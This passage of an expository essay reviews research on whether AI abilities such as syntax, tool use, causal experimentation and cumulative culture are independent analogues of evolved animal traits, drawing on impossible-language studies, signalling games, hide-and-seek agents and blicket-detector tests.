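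Andrew Lampinen objected in 2024 that the comparison was unfair because the human participants had received instructions, while the models had received only the test sentences. According to *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026), he put two worked examples before each test item, which was still less help than the people had. The larger of his two models then outperformed humans on almost all the nested structures. The paper also describes Byung-Doh Oh and Tal Linzen's explanation that a model has perfect access to a great deal of earlier text, while a person has to remember it.

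Centre-embedding is harder for models, as it is for people. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) introduces CenterBench, a test built from 360 sentences with one to six levels of embedding. Half the sentences describe plausible events, such as a mouse evading a cat. The rest have the same structure but pair nouns with the wrong verbs, so that mailmen prescribe medicine and doctors deliver mail. A model that follows the grammar should do equally well on both.

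The researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' accuracy across all questions fell from about 80 percent at one level to between 24 and 52 percent at six levels. The table gives Claude's scores on the easiest questions, which ask who did what to whom. "Reasoning" means the model wrote out intermediate steps before it answered.

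| Levels of embedding | Plausible | Implausible | Plausible, with reasoning | Implausible, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 95.4% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 88.4% | 81.8% | 99.5% | 93.4% |
| 4 | 87.0% | 53.0% | 97.4% | 93.4% |
| 6 | 80.9% | 43.0% | 94.6% | 91.9% |

Once the grammar became difficult, Claude without reasoning evidently relied on knowledge of what usually happens in the world. With reasoning, the gap at six levels of embedding shrank from 37.9 points to 2.7. Claude still answered only about 60 percent of the hardest questions correctly at that depth, but those questions test more than syntax. For instance, they ask for the consequence of a character's "involvement", and without reasoning Claude got more than half of the plausible ones wrong even at one level of embedding.

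The human baseline is too small to rank people against models. Twenty-four volunteers each read one sentence with up to four levels and answered all six kinds of question about one character in it. On plausible sentences, they scored 83, 67, 39 and 72 percent at one, two, three and four levels. Each figure comes from three people answering six questions about a single sentence, which probably explains why people seem to do better at four levels than at three. The models are also more than a year old, and stronger ones have replaced them, so their scores are better read as a minimum for what such systems can do than as a maximum.

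Explaining a sentence's structure is a different task from understanding the sentence. In *Large Linguistic Models* (2023, revised 2025), Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes asked models to identify different kinds of recursion and draw diagrams of sentences. Jason Pohl of UC Berkeley reports that the tests used 120 complex sentences, including ambiguous ones such as "Eliza wanted her cast out", which could be about a person or a plaster cast. OpenAI's o1, which reasons step by step, did far better than GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1. Quanta Magazine (2025) compares o1's analyses to those of a graduate student in linguistics.

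A model could have learned this skill from linguistics textbooks, in which case it got the analysis from linguists as well as the grammar from speakers. Memorised examples can't explain all of its success, because one of the tests used a made-up language. *Large language models have learned to use language* (Lupyan, 2025) points out that children use language skilfully before they can judge explicitly whether a sentence is grammatical. A model that failed at diagrams could therefore still have syntax, and o1's success at them is mostly evidence of its ability to reason.

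### Languages that no human speaks

A learner that can pick up any pattern will pick up human syntax too, even if it shares nothing with the human mind. Chomsky and two co-authors made this objection in a 2023 newspaper essay that described language models as "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". An impossible language is one that children could not acquire because it breaks the constraints on human grammar. The usual examples have rules that count words instead of referring to phrases.

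*Mission: Impossible Language Models* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) tested the claim by turning English into impossible languages. The table applies some of the paper's rules to an invented sentence, treating each word as one token.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary English | The old dog chases cats in the park |
| Words in even positions first, counting from zero | The dog cats the old chases in park |
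| Everything after a random marker R reversed | The old dog R park the in cats chases |
| Verb ending S right after the verb (control) | The old dog chase S cats in the park |
| Verb ending S four words later | The old dog chase cats in the park S |

Other versions shuffled the tokens in each sentence. One rearranged all sentences of a given length in the same way, and another gave each sentence its own random order.

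For each language, the researchers trained new copies of GPT-2 small, a model with just over 100 million parameters, from five random starting points. They measured perplexity on 10,000 test sentences throughout training. Ordinary English had lower perplexity than any of its shuffled versions, and random shuffling had the highest. Reversal made much less difference, and misplacing the verb ending made hardly any. In a closer test of the verb endings, GPT-2 predicted them best when they came right after the verb, but it also learned to predict them, less well, when they came four tokens or words later.

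The random shuffle is a poor test of bias, because nobody could predict it. If a new random order applies to every sentence, even an ideal learner will have higher perplexity. A rule that someone could undo is different. Suppose a reversible rule *f* turns each English sentence *x* into a new sentence *f*(*x*) of the same length. The new sentence is then exactly as probable in the new language as the old one was in English:

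P(*f*(*x*)) = P(*x*)

An ideal learner would therefore reach the same perplexity in both. If GPT-2 does worse on the reversible version, the difference comes from how it learns. Kallini and colleagues attribute the difference to information locality, meaning that words that help predict each other tend to be close together. Shuffling separates these words, while reversing a whole sentence keeps them close.

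### Does the result hold beyond English?

In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 12 languages from four families, using translations of the same sentences. In 11 of them, the real language had lower average perplexity than all its shuffled versions at every point they checked. In Italian, swapping neighbouring tokens made no significant difference. But they found no general boundary between real and impossible languages. Russian, Turkish and Arabic had higher perplexity than English with its tokens shuffled in groups of three.

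They also tried word orders that people could presumably learn but that no known language uses, such as "small three these dogs". GPT-2's perplexity did not distinguish these from attested orders, but a test of how well it generalised did.

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, got a different result when they compared nine real languages with versions altered by six rules. GPT-2 learned the real language more easily in 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce. The real language was easier to learn for eight of the nine when the rule swapped every pair of neighbouring tokens, but for only two when it reversed whole sentences or exchanged just the first and third tokens.

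These two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Yang and colleagues mostly used heavy shuffling, while several of Ziv and colleagues' rules barely change a sentence. Many of the learning curves in Ziv's study almost coincided, and a count of wins gives a tiny difference the same weight as a large one. The studies also tokenized text differently and used different training schedules. Ziv and colleagues accept that such choices could change the results, but argue that a real preference for human language should not depend on them. That is a reasonable criticism of using GPT-2's learning curves to explain why human languages have the form they do.

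The preference also depends on the network's design. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that, in one small dataset, GPT-2's prediction error was about twice as high for reversed English and for a counting rule about negation as for normal English. An older kind of network, the LSTM, showed hardly any difference. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a structured starting point that developers give a model before it sees any ordinary text. This starting point made reversed sentences harder for the model to process.

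Model size also matters. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-2 with models of up to 14 billion parameters. The percentages below are how much higher perplexity was for the altered language than for its English control.

| Rule | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 39.3% |
| Same shuffle for each sentence length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 17.0% |
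| Even positions first | 30.3% | 15.0% | 10.1% |
| Part of sentence reversed | 9.9% | 6.9% | 2.9% |
| Verb ending four words late | 32.9% | 13.2% | 1.2% |

Within the Qwen family, the gap for the random shuffle grew from 33.6 percent in the smallest model to 39.3 percent in the largest, while the gaps for the reversible rules shrank. Jia and colleagues say this is because larger models depend more on meaning, which the random shuffle destroys. A simpler explanation is that larger models are better learners and so come closer to the ideal on reversible rules, but no model can predict a random order.

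This supports Chomsky's side more than the GPT-2 results did, but the larger models were already fluent in English before the researchers trained them further on the altered text. The experiment therefore shows that a large English-trained model can adapt to scrambled English. A large model trained from scratch might still learn real languages more easily than altered ones.

### What does the objection establish?

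*Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) sets out the Chomskyan case with evidence from brain scans. Activity in a network that includes Broca's area, a region important for language, falls when people learn invented rules based on the linear order of words, but not when they learn rules based on phrases. The paper argues that if language models learn both kinds equally well, they can't reveal which mental structures children use. In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) go further and argue that success with even some impossible languages refutes the models as accounts of human learning.

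Futrell and Mahowald, who also worked on the 2024 experiments, reply that critics confuse what a model learns from with what it can represent. A model trained on strings of words can develop an internal hierarchy, just as children get a grammar from streams of sound. They also deny that a model must learn only possible languages to be useful, since people may not meet that standard either. In a 2003 brain-scan study by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, adults learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one, though their brains processed the two kinds of rule differently.

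Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, criticise both sides. They find that the probabilities models assign don't reliably identify impossible sentences. They also say that linguists lack a solid theory of what is impossible and that direct comparisons with people are missing. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, propose using models to look for the biases that favour human languages, and refining the models' designs as the evidence improves.

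The Chomskyan objection is strong against treating a language model as a theory of the human mind, but much weaker against the claim that different machinery can implement human syntax. If anything, a learner with few human biases that acquires human grammar is better evidence for that claim. But a learner that can master almost any pattern can't explain why human languages have the patterns they do. That explanation would have to come from human brains or from the way languages change as people pass them on.

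### Training on a child's share of words

Developers now train language models on trillions of words, far more than anyone hears in a lifetime. A critic could argue that models need so much text because they lack something children have. The BabyLM Challenge, a research competition that began in 2023, tests this by limiting the training text. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026) describes its two main tracks, one allowing fewer than 10 million words and the other fewer than 100 million. Ten million is roughly what a child hears in the first two to five years. The organisers' report, *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025), cites entries that tried methods such as reordering the training sentences by difficulty.

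The impossible-language experiments provide some of the best evidence about learning from child-sized input. Kallini and colleagues used the BabyLM text. Yang and colleagues then repeated their English experiment with only 10 million words and got the same ranking of languages. A small general-purpose network can therefore develop a preference for real word order from about as much language as a young child hears, without any built-in grammar.

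That is still far from how a child learns. Models usually go through the same text many times. With Ziv's settings, GPT-2 went through its 90 million tokens about 17 times if every training example was full length. Children hear most sentences once, but they also see what people are talking about and can get a response when they speak. Limiting the amount of text also does not make the result more independent of humans, because all 10 million words still come from people who already had syntax.

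### Agents that start without a language

Experiments in which the learners have no human text are a closer analogue of a replay. Solé and Seoane suggest studying "synthetic minds" as an alternative to comparing species. To study language, researchers put two or more artificial agents in a situation where they can succeed only by sending each other signals. Many of these experiments are versions of the signalling games that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969.

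*Math Takes Two* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which a sender has to identify a target among distractors. Here is a small invented version with nine objects, one for each combination of three colours and three shapes. Each message has two symbols, and each symbol can be 1, 2 or 3.

1. The program picks a target, say a red triangle, and three other objects as distractors.
2. The sender, a neural network, receives only the target and produces a message. Its parameters start at random, so the message might be 31.
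3. The receiver, another network, gets the message 31 and the four objects in random order, and picks one. At first it is right a quarter of the time.
4. If it picks the red triangle, both networks earn a reward, and the training program makes the same message and choice more likely next time. If it picks wrongly, neither earns anything.
5. The program repeats this thousands of times with different targets, until the two networks have settled on a code that works.

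With only four candidates, the receiver can sometimes identify the right object from a partial description. If only one candidate is red, "red" is enough. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) explains that the task becomes harder as the number of candidates grows. When all nine objects are candidates, the task is equivalent to a reconstruction game, in which the receiver must work out the whole object from the message alone.

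The reward doesn't require a compositional code, in which one position stands for colour and the other for shape. There are nine possible messages for nine objects, so the networks can pair them up in 9!, or 362,880, ways, and every one of these codes works perfectly. Only 72 of them, or one in 5,040, are compositional, because there are two ways to assign the positions, six ways to assign symbols to colours and six to assign symbols to shapes. If the networks regularly develop a compositional code, something other than success at the task must be favouring it.

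### Which conditions favour a code with parts?

*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes evidence that compositional codes need a particular range of memory and message capacity. If the agents in the example could send only one symbol, they would have three messages for nine objects and could not specify both colour and shape. If their networks had too much memory, they could memorise nine unrelated messages. As in Kirby's experiments with people, a code with parts becomes useful when the agents must describe combinations they have never seen.

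Larger populations can also help agents develop structured messages. *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025) reports an experiment in which agents with limited capacity had to cooperate to find food and received no training on human language. In larger populations, their messages scored highly on topographic similarity, which measures whether similar meanings have similar messages. In the toy example, a code that uses 11 for a red triangle and 12 for a red circle would score well, because the objects differ in one feature and the messages differ in one symbol. The agents' language also changed gradually across a ring of neighbours, somewhat as dialects do. But a high score on a limited set of symbolic inputs does not show that the agents could describe an unlimited range of things.

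Agents can also generalise by means other than compositionality. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* discusses a study in which letting the receiver signal that it had not understood helped the pair communicate about new things but made their code less compositional. Other features of grammar seem to depend on the need to communicate. *Math Takes Two* cites a 2024 finding that case marking, which shows who did what to whom, and efficient word order arise only when the agents have to communicate.

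It is much less clear whether anything like recursion has emerged in such games, most of which give it little opportunity to. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) uses a typical message space, in which every message has the same number of symbols from a fixed vocabulary. The fixed length limits the number of possible messages, as it does with the chimpanzees' pairs of calls. The objects being described usually have a fixed list of features too, so agents would earn no extra reward for putting one phrase inside another. A fair test would need nested meanings, such as "the box behind the box behind the tree", and messages that could grow longer to express them. *Math Takes Two* provides a partial test by examining whether agents can extend their symbols to quantities they have never seen.

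Some recent experiments replace the simple networks with already trained language models. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* describes one in which a single Llama model served as both sender and receiver. Language models can reach agreement much faster, and *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) uses them to compare the biases of models and people. But they were trained on enormous amounts of human language, so a compositional code between them would be no more independent of humans than the syntax of any other language model.

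Agents trained without human text still depend on people, because their designers choose the task, the messages and the reward, and can change any of them until a structured code appears. Researchers can rerun a game thousands of times and count the outcomes, which helps them find out which conditions lead to compositionality, but not how often evolution would create those conditions. The usual games also reward both agents whenever the message gets through, so neither has a reason to deceive the other or withhold information. Animals' interests rarely align so completely. If the urge to share meanings was the improbable part of language, the designers have already built it into the game.

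## Which other AI abilities resemble recurring traits, and which resemble one-off traits?

Language models inherited their syntax from people, so they don't count as a second origin of it. Other AI abilities may have arisen more independently. An ability resembles a recurring trait if it has appeared in systems that learned in different ways and without human examples. An ability that has appeared only in systems built on human text is more like a tradition that has spread to a new group of learners.

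The answer is often mixed, as it is for vision. Brains that use image-forming eyes evolved several times, and many artificial networks that recognise objects also process an image in stages, starting with edges. Solé and Seoane report that engineers built this staged design into early networks and that later ones inherited it. But training often tunes the individual units, and some come to respond much as nerve cells do in people looking at the same kind of object. This makes sense because edges are among the simplest and most salient features of natural images. The tuning therefore looks like convergence, although the stages were partly the engineers' idea.

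### Tool use in a game of hide-and-seek

The best-known case of AI tool use without human examples comes from *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), which placed simulated agents in an arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. One to three hiders had to stay out of sight of one to three seekers. The seekers could not move for the first 40 percent of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. At each time step after that, the hiders gained a point if all of them were out of sight and lost one if a seeker could see any of them, while the seekers received the opposite score. Agents received no reward for touching objects.

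The agents learned through reinforcement learning, in which a program makes an action more likely if it led to a reward. They practised against agents that were learning at the same time, so their opponents improved as they did. Six strategies appeared in turn:

1. Hiders ran away and seekers chased them.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders pushed boxes together and locked them in place as shelters.
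3. After another 75 million, seekers used ramps to get over the walls of the shelters.
4. Ten million games later, hiders moved the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them there.
5. By 380 million games, seekers were climbing a locked ramp onto a box and riding the box to the shelter. The simulator let them push a box while standing on it.
6. Hiders responded by locking every box before they built anything.

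The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last.

A seeker that moves a ramp into place and climbs it is using a tool in the broad sense that biologists apply to animals. Like the octopuses' coconut shells, the box shelters would not meet the stricter definition, because the agents let go of the boxes before using them as shelter.

Nobody showed the agents a shelter or a ramp in use, so they are a much better analogue of a separate origin than any language model. But the designers had already solved some problems that animals face. One action attached the nearest object to the agent, and another locked it in place, so the agents needed no hand or beak. Colbourne and Auersperg think most animals also lack the urge to combine objects. The agents didn't need that urge, because an agent that tries actions at random will keep picking up boxes.

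The agents also learned less than their shelters suggest. Baker and colleagues gave them five new tasks with the same kinds of object. On three of these, they did slightly better than agents that started from scratch and agents that had trained by seeking out unfamiliar situations. But when the task was to build a shelter around a cylinder, they learned a little more slowly than agents that started from scratch, despite long practice with shelters. In failing to apply an old skill to a new task, they resemble digger wasps more than chimpanzees.

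Current language models can use a different kind of tool, such as a search engine or a program they have just written, but they don't have to discover that such tools exist. Their training text includes manuals and a lot of code, developers describe the available tools in the models' instructions, and further training rewards the models for using tools well.

Toolformer, a system that researchers at Meta described in 2023, is an early example. People wrote a few samples of text containing requests to tools such as a calculator, and a language model followed these samples to add many more requests to ordinary text. A program kept only the requests whose results made the next words easier to predict, and the model was then trained on the text with those requests. The model learned when a calculator helps, but people had supplied the calculator and shown the model how to call it. This is closer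 to a child learning to use a spoon than to a crow discovering that it can probe with a stick.

### Recalling causes and finding them

A language model can state that smoking causes cancer without investigating anything, because people have written it down many times. Researchers therefore try to distinguish recalling causal facts from discovering them. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) describes two attempts from 2024. In one, 17 language models had to infer causes from statements about correlations, and they did little better than chance. In the other, models did much worse on causal questions about events after their training data ended. Newer models have since replaced those systems.

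More recent experiments let the model run its own tests. Many use a version of the blicket detector, a machine that psychologists designed to study causal learning in children. The machine turns on when the right objects are on it, and the learner has to work out which objects those are and what rule the machine follows. Under an OR rule, any one of the right objects is enough, while an AND rule requires all of them.

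Suppose a learner knows that two of four objects matter. There are six possible pairs and two rules, which makes 12 hypotheses. The information that a test provides, in bits, is

information = log₂(hypotheses before the test / hypotheses after it)

If object 1 turns the machine on by itself, only the three OR pairs that include it remain possible, so the learner gains log₂(12/3), or 2 bits. If the machine stays off, nine hypotheses remain, and the gain is only about 0.4 bits. A learner can identify any OR pair by testing three of the objects one at a time. Under an AND rule, the machine stays off in all three tests and all six AND pairs remain possible, so the learner then has to test combinations.

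In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave a four-object version to six language models and 102 adults, with half the adults assigned to each rule. Both the adults and the models could choose which objects to test and when to stop. The table shows how often they identified both the objects and the rule correctly.

| Learner | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
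| Adults | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 33% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 4% | 46% |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models fell short of the "top" humans on AND rules, but no model could have beaten that group, because they defined it as people with perfect scores. GPT-5 also used slightly fewer tests when it succeeded on an AND rule, averaging 10.4 compared with 11.2 for successful adults. The models' scores are less precise than they look, because each model's 24 attempts per rule were six arrangements repeated four times, at a setting that leaves little variation between repeats. Stronger models have been released since GPT-5, which dates from August 2025.

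Choosing tests helped people only if they saw the results. On AND rules, 69 percent of the adults who ran their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45 percent of those who watched another person's tests. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of another person's tests instead, and only 12 percent of them succeeded.

In this experiment, GPT-5 had to discover the cause itself, because it can't have memorised which two objects turn on a new machine. But it may have learned its method from human text, which is full of advice about how to run a fair test. Alderete and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which language models favoured OR rules, as human adults do and young children don't. AND rules are harder for anyone to establish, but we would also expect the models to share the adult bias if they had absorbed adult habits of reasoning from adult writing.

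The task also demands less than the one New Caledonian crows failed, because the learner chooses from a short list of actions and doesn't have to devise a new one.

Alderete and colleagues at the company Amigo AI tried a harder version in which the machine's rule changes partway through. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 two kinds of help. One was a four-stage plan: test single objects, test combinations, reason about the results, then verify the answer. The other was a second model that checked for signs that a rule had stopped working and, if it found them, prompted the first model to look for a new one. The plan accounted for 94 percent of the gain in accuracy, while the second model helped the first avoid settling on the old rule.

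They interpret the monitor as a way for a system to expand the set of hypotheses it can consider. But the designers had anticipated the surprise and written the monitor to detect it, so the experiment mostly measures how much a good hint helps. They had also written monitors for machines that respond to the order of the objects and for machines that work only some of the time, but those monitors brought no reliable benefit.

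The ability to run causal experiments would look more like a recurring trait if AI systems trained without human text could do it well, but there is little evidence so far that they can. In a 2022 study that Alderete and colleagues cite, reinforcement-learning agents learned the causal arrangements they encountered in training but couldn't handle new ones.

### Learning over generations

Cumulative culture, in its simplest form, has appeared in AI agents without human examples. Cook, Lu and colleagues set a demanding standard for it in *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024). If each of *G* generations has *T* steps of experience, the last generation must outperform a single agent that learns for all *G* × *T* steps. Sasaki and Biro compared chains of pigeons with lone birds in much the same way.

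The agents had to discover a hidden sequence of digits, visit goals on a grid in an unknown order, or find a short route between cities that they couldn't fully see. In one version of the experiment, every generation began with a new, random network. The new agent shared its world with the best agent of the previous generation and could watch it, but got no reward for copying it. The chance of seeing the older agent fell steadily from 100 percent to zero, so the new agent eventually had to act alone.

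On the digit task, agents that had learned from one earlier generation outperformed a single agent trained for the equivalent of five generations, partly because the single agent kept habits it had formed early in training. Resetting part of its network also helped, and agents did best with both resets and generations. Some of the benefit of generations therefore comes from starting afresh rather than from learning by watching earlier agents.

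In the other version, the networks stayed fixed after an initial period of training, and only their short-term memory changed. During that training, the agents could watch a guide that had access to the answer but made errors. On the digit task, agents relied on the guide and explored too little if it was too accurate, and never learned to benefit from others if it was too erratic. With a suitable guide, later generations beat both the single-lifetime agents and the guide.

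These results satisfy Mesoudi and Thornton's core criteria for cumulative culture. But the experimenters helped by choosing the best agent of each generation for the next one to watch, whereas animals have to work out for themselves whom to copy. The tasks also limited how much the agents could improve. They found shorter routes between cities over the generations but, like the pigeons, could not improve on the shortest possible one.

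### What accumulates among language models?

Language models can pass on much richer material than routes and digits. In *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models*, Perez, Léger and colleagues (2024) had models rewrite stories they received from their neighbours. In a chain of 50 models, the stories alternated between periods of no change and bursts of revision. In groups of ten, the stories usually became more alike, and did so fastest when every model received all the others' stories. The researchers call their results preliminary. They measured the texts' similarity rather than their quality, so the stories may have changed without improving.

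*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a more ambitious attempt by researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin. They placed 20 language-model agents in a simulated world where the agents had to find food, could reproduce, and died after at most 100 time steps. Agents could send messages and leave written notes, or artefacts, that others could read, edit and pass on. The underlying model never changed, so the agents' culture could develop only through these messages and notes.

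The researchers measured accumulation in three ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each artefact's novelty from 0 to 5 by comparing it with all the earlier ones in the same run. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged which earlier artefacts had influenced each new one, so the researchers could draw a family tree. They also calculated each artefact's complexity from features such as vocabulary and sentence structure.

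Most artefacts scored zero for novelty. In the standard condition, 0.19 percent had medium scores, above 3, and 0.21 percent had high scores, above 4.2. A high score doesn't necessarily indicate an invention, because the score depends on what already exists. For example, the note "Hello, I'm alive!" scored 5 at the start of one run.

Most human products are also small variations on earlier ones, so low novelty doesn't rule out accumulation. The researchers put more weight on the family trees. The longest line of descent averaged 175 steps in the standard condition, whereas lines stayed short when agents could write artefacts but not read them. This is fairly good evidence that agents reused what they read, but weaker evidence that they improved it, since a long line of notes may be mostly restatements.

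The core criteria require performance to improve, but reading artefacts didn't improve survival, one obvious measure of performance. Populations that couldn't read artefacts lasted 2,251 time steps on average, compared with 1,671 in the standard condition. The researchers suggest that these agents survived longer because they had less to process.

The agents' culture was not new either. Their artefacts included a collaboration wiki, a plan for dominating the grid and a manifesto for freedom, and a model that has read about wikis and manifestos doesn't need to invent them.

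### Are large models a cultural technology?

In 2025 Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in *Science* that people should think of large models as cultural and social technologies rather than as intelligent agents. They compared them with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information gathered by many others. On this view, a chatbot that explains photosynthesis is a new way of consulting the people who studied plants.

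The view fits the wikis and manifestos well, but not the hide-and-seek agents, which had no human culture to pass on. However, it was a claim about large models that learn from human output.

In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) argue that a program trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which helped lead to quantum physics, could not have predicted the result. To go beyond existing data, a system has to generate new data. They hoped that groups of interacting agents would do this, but judged that the algorithms of the time "still fail at compounding innovation", in which each innovation opens the way to the next. Two sides competing in a game eventually run out of new strategies. Baker and colleagues likewise doubted that hide-and-seek in its existing form would go beyond six stages.

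Discoveries may be easier to make in mathematics, because new theorems follow from old ones without new observations. In 2023, Bernardino Romera-Paredes of Google DeepMind and colleagues described one such discovery in *Nature*. They used their system, FunSearch, to look for large cap sets, which are collections of points with no three in a line, on a grid with three positions along each dimension. A language model wrote short programs for building such sets, another program scored them and kept the best, and the model then tried to improve on those. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, while the largest known before had 496. Anyone can check by computer that no three of the points are in a line, without having to trust the model or the company.

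A system built on a large model can therefore do more than pass on what people already know. This counts against a narrow version of the cultural-technology view, but less against the comparison with writing and markets, which also help people produce new things.

However, a new result doesn't mean the ability arose independently. A model that learned from human text and code has not invented mathematics separately, any more than a student who proves a new theorem has. People had also chosen the cap-set problem and written the program that scored the answers. A second origin of open-ended culture would require agents that started without human knowledge and kept finding new kinds of improvement. Self-play programs have discovered strong strategies in the board game Go without studying human games, but the game's rules determined what counted as an improvement.

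### Why ease of training is a poor guide to ease of evolving

If an ability needs certain conditions in order to evolve, the chance that a lineage evolves it has two parts:

P(ability evolves) = P(conditions arise) × P(ability evolves, given the conditions)

Training gives evidence only about how likely an ability is to develop once the right conditions exist, because the designers supply those conditions. If agents learn to use ramps in every run, that probability is probably close to 1. But if only 1 lineage in 1,000 ever meets similar conditions, no more than about 1 in 1,000 will evolve the ability.

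Even the second part may differ greatly between training and evolution. The hide-and-seek agents reached the fourth stage in 34 hours, but they needed 132 million games to do it. A clumsy animal may starve rather than just lose a game, and a larger brain uses energy before it has proved useful. Designers can also change the settings until training works, which nobody does for evolution. Baker and colleagues normally used batches of 64,000 pieces of experience to update their agents, and found that training never succeeded with batches of 16,000 or fewer.

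Ease of training also depends on what data is available. Among animals, flexible tool use evolved several times, while recursive syntax, as far as we know, evolved once. Yet engineers built programs that wrote fluent text before they built robots that could reliably handle unfamiliar objects, largely because the internet contains a vast amount of text but far less information about how to move a hand. Ease of training therefore doesn't measure how easily an ability evolves.

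The last column of the table below rates how good an analogue each ability is for an independent origin, regardless of how well the AI systems perform.

| Ability | Pattern in animals | Route in AI | Dependence on human data | Strength of the analogy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using objects as tools | Several origins | Self-play in a simulated world | No human examples, but people designed the world and the actions | Moderate |
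| Using software tools | No close equivalent | Human text, instructions and rewards | High | Weak |
| Choosing tests to find a cause | Basic causal learning is widespread; good evidence of inventing an intervention from observation alone only in humans | Language models choosing from a menu of tests | High | Weak |
| Recursive syntax | One known origin | Predicting human text | Very high | Very weak |
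| Cumulative culture, core criteria | At least two origins | Reinforcement learning over generations | No human examples, but people chose the tasks and the agents to copy | Moderate |
| Open-ended culture | One known origin | Large models adding to human culture | Very high | Very weak |
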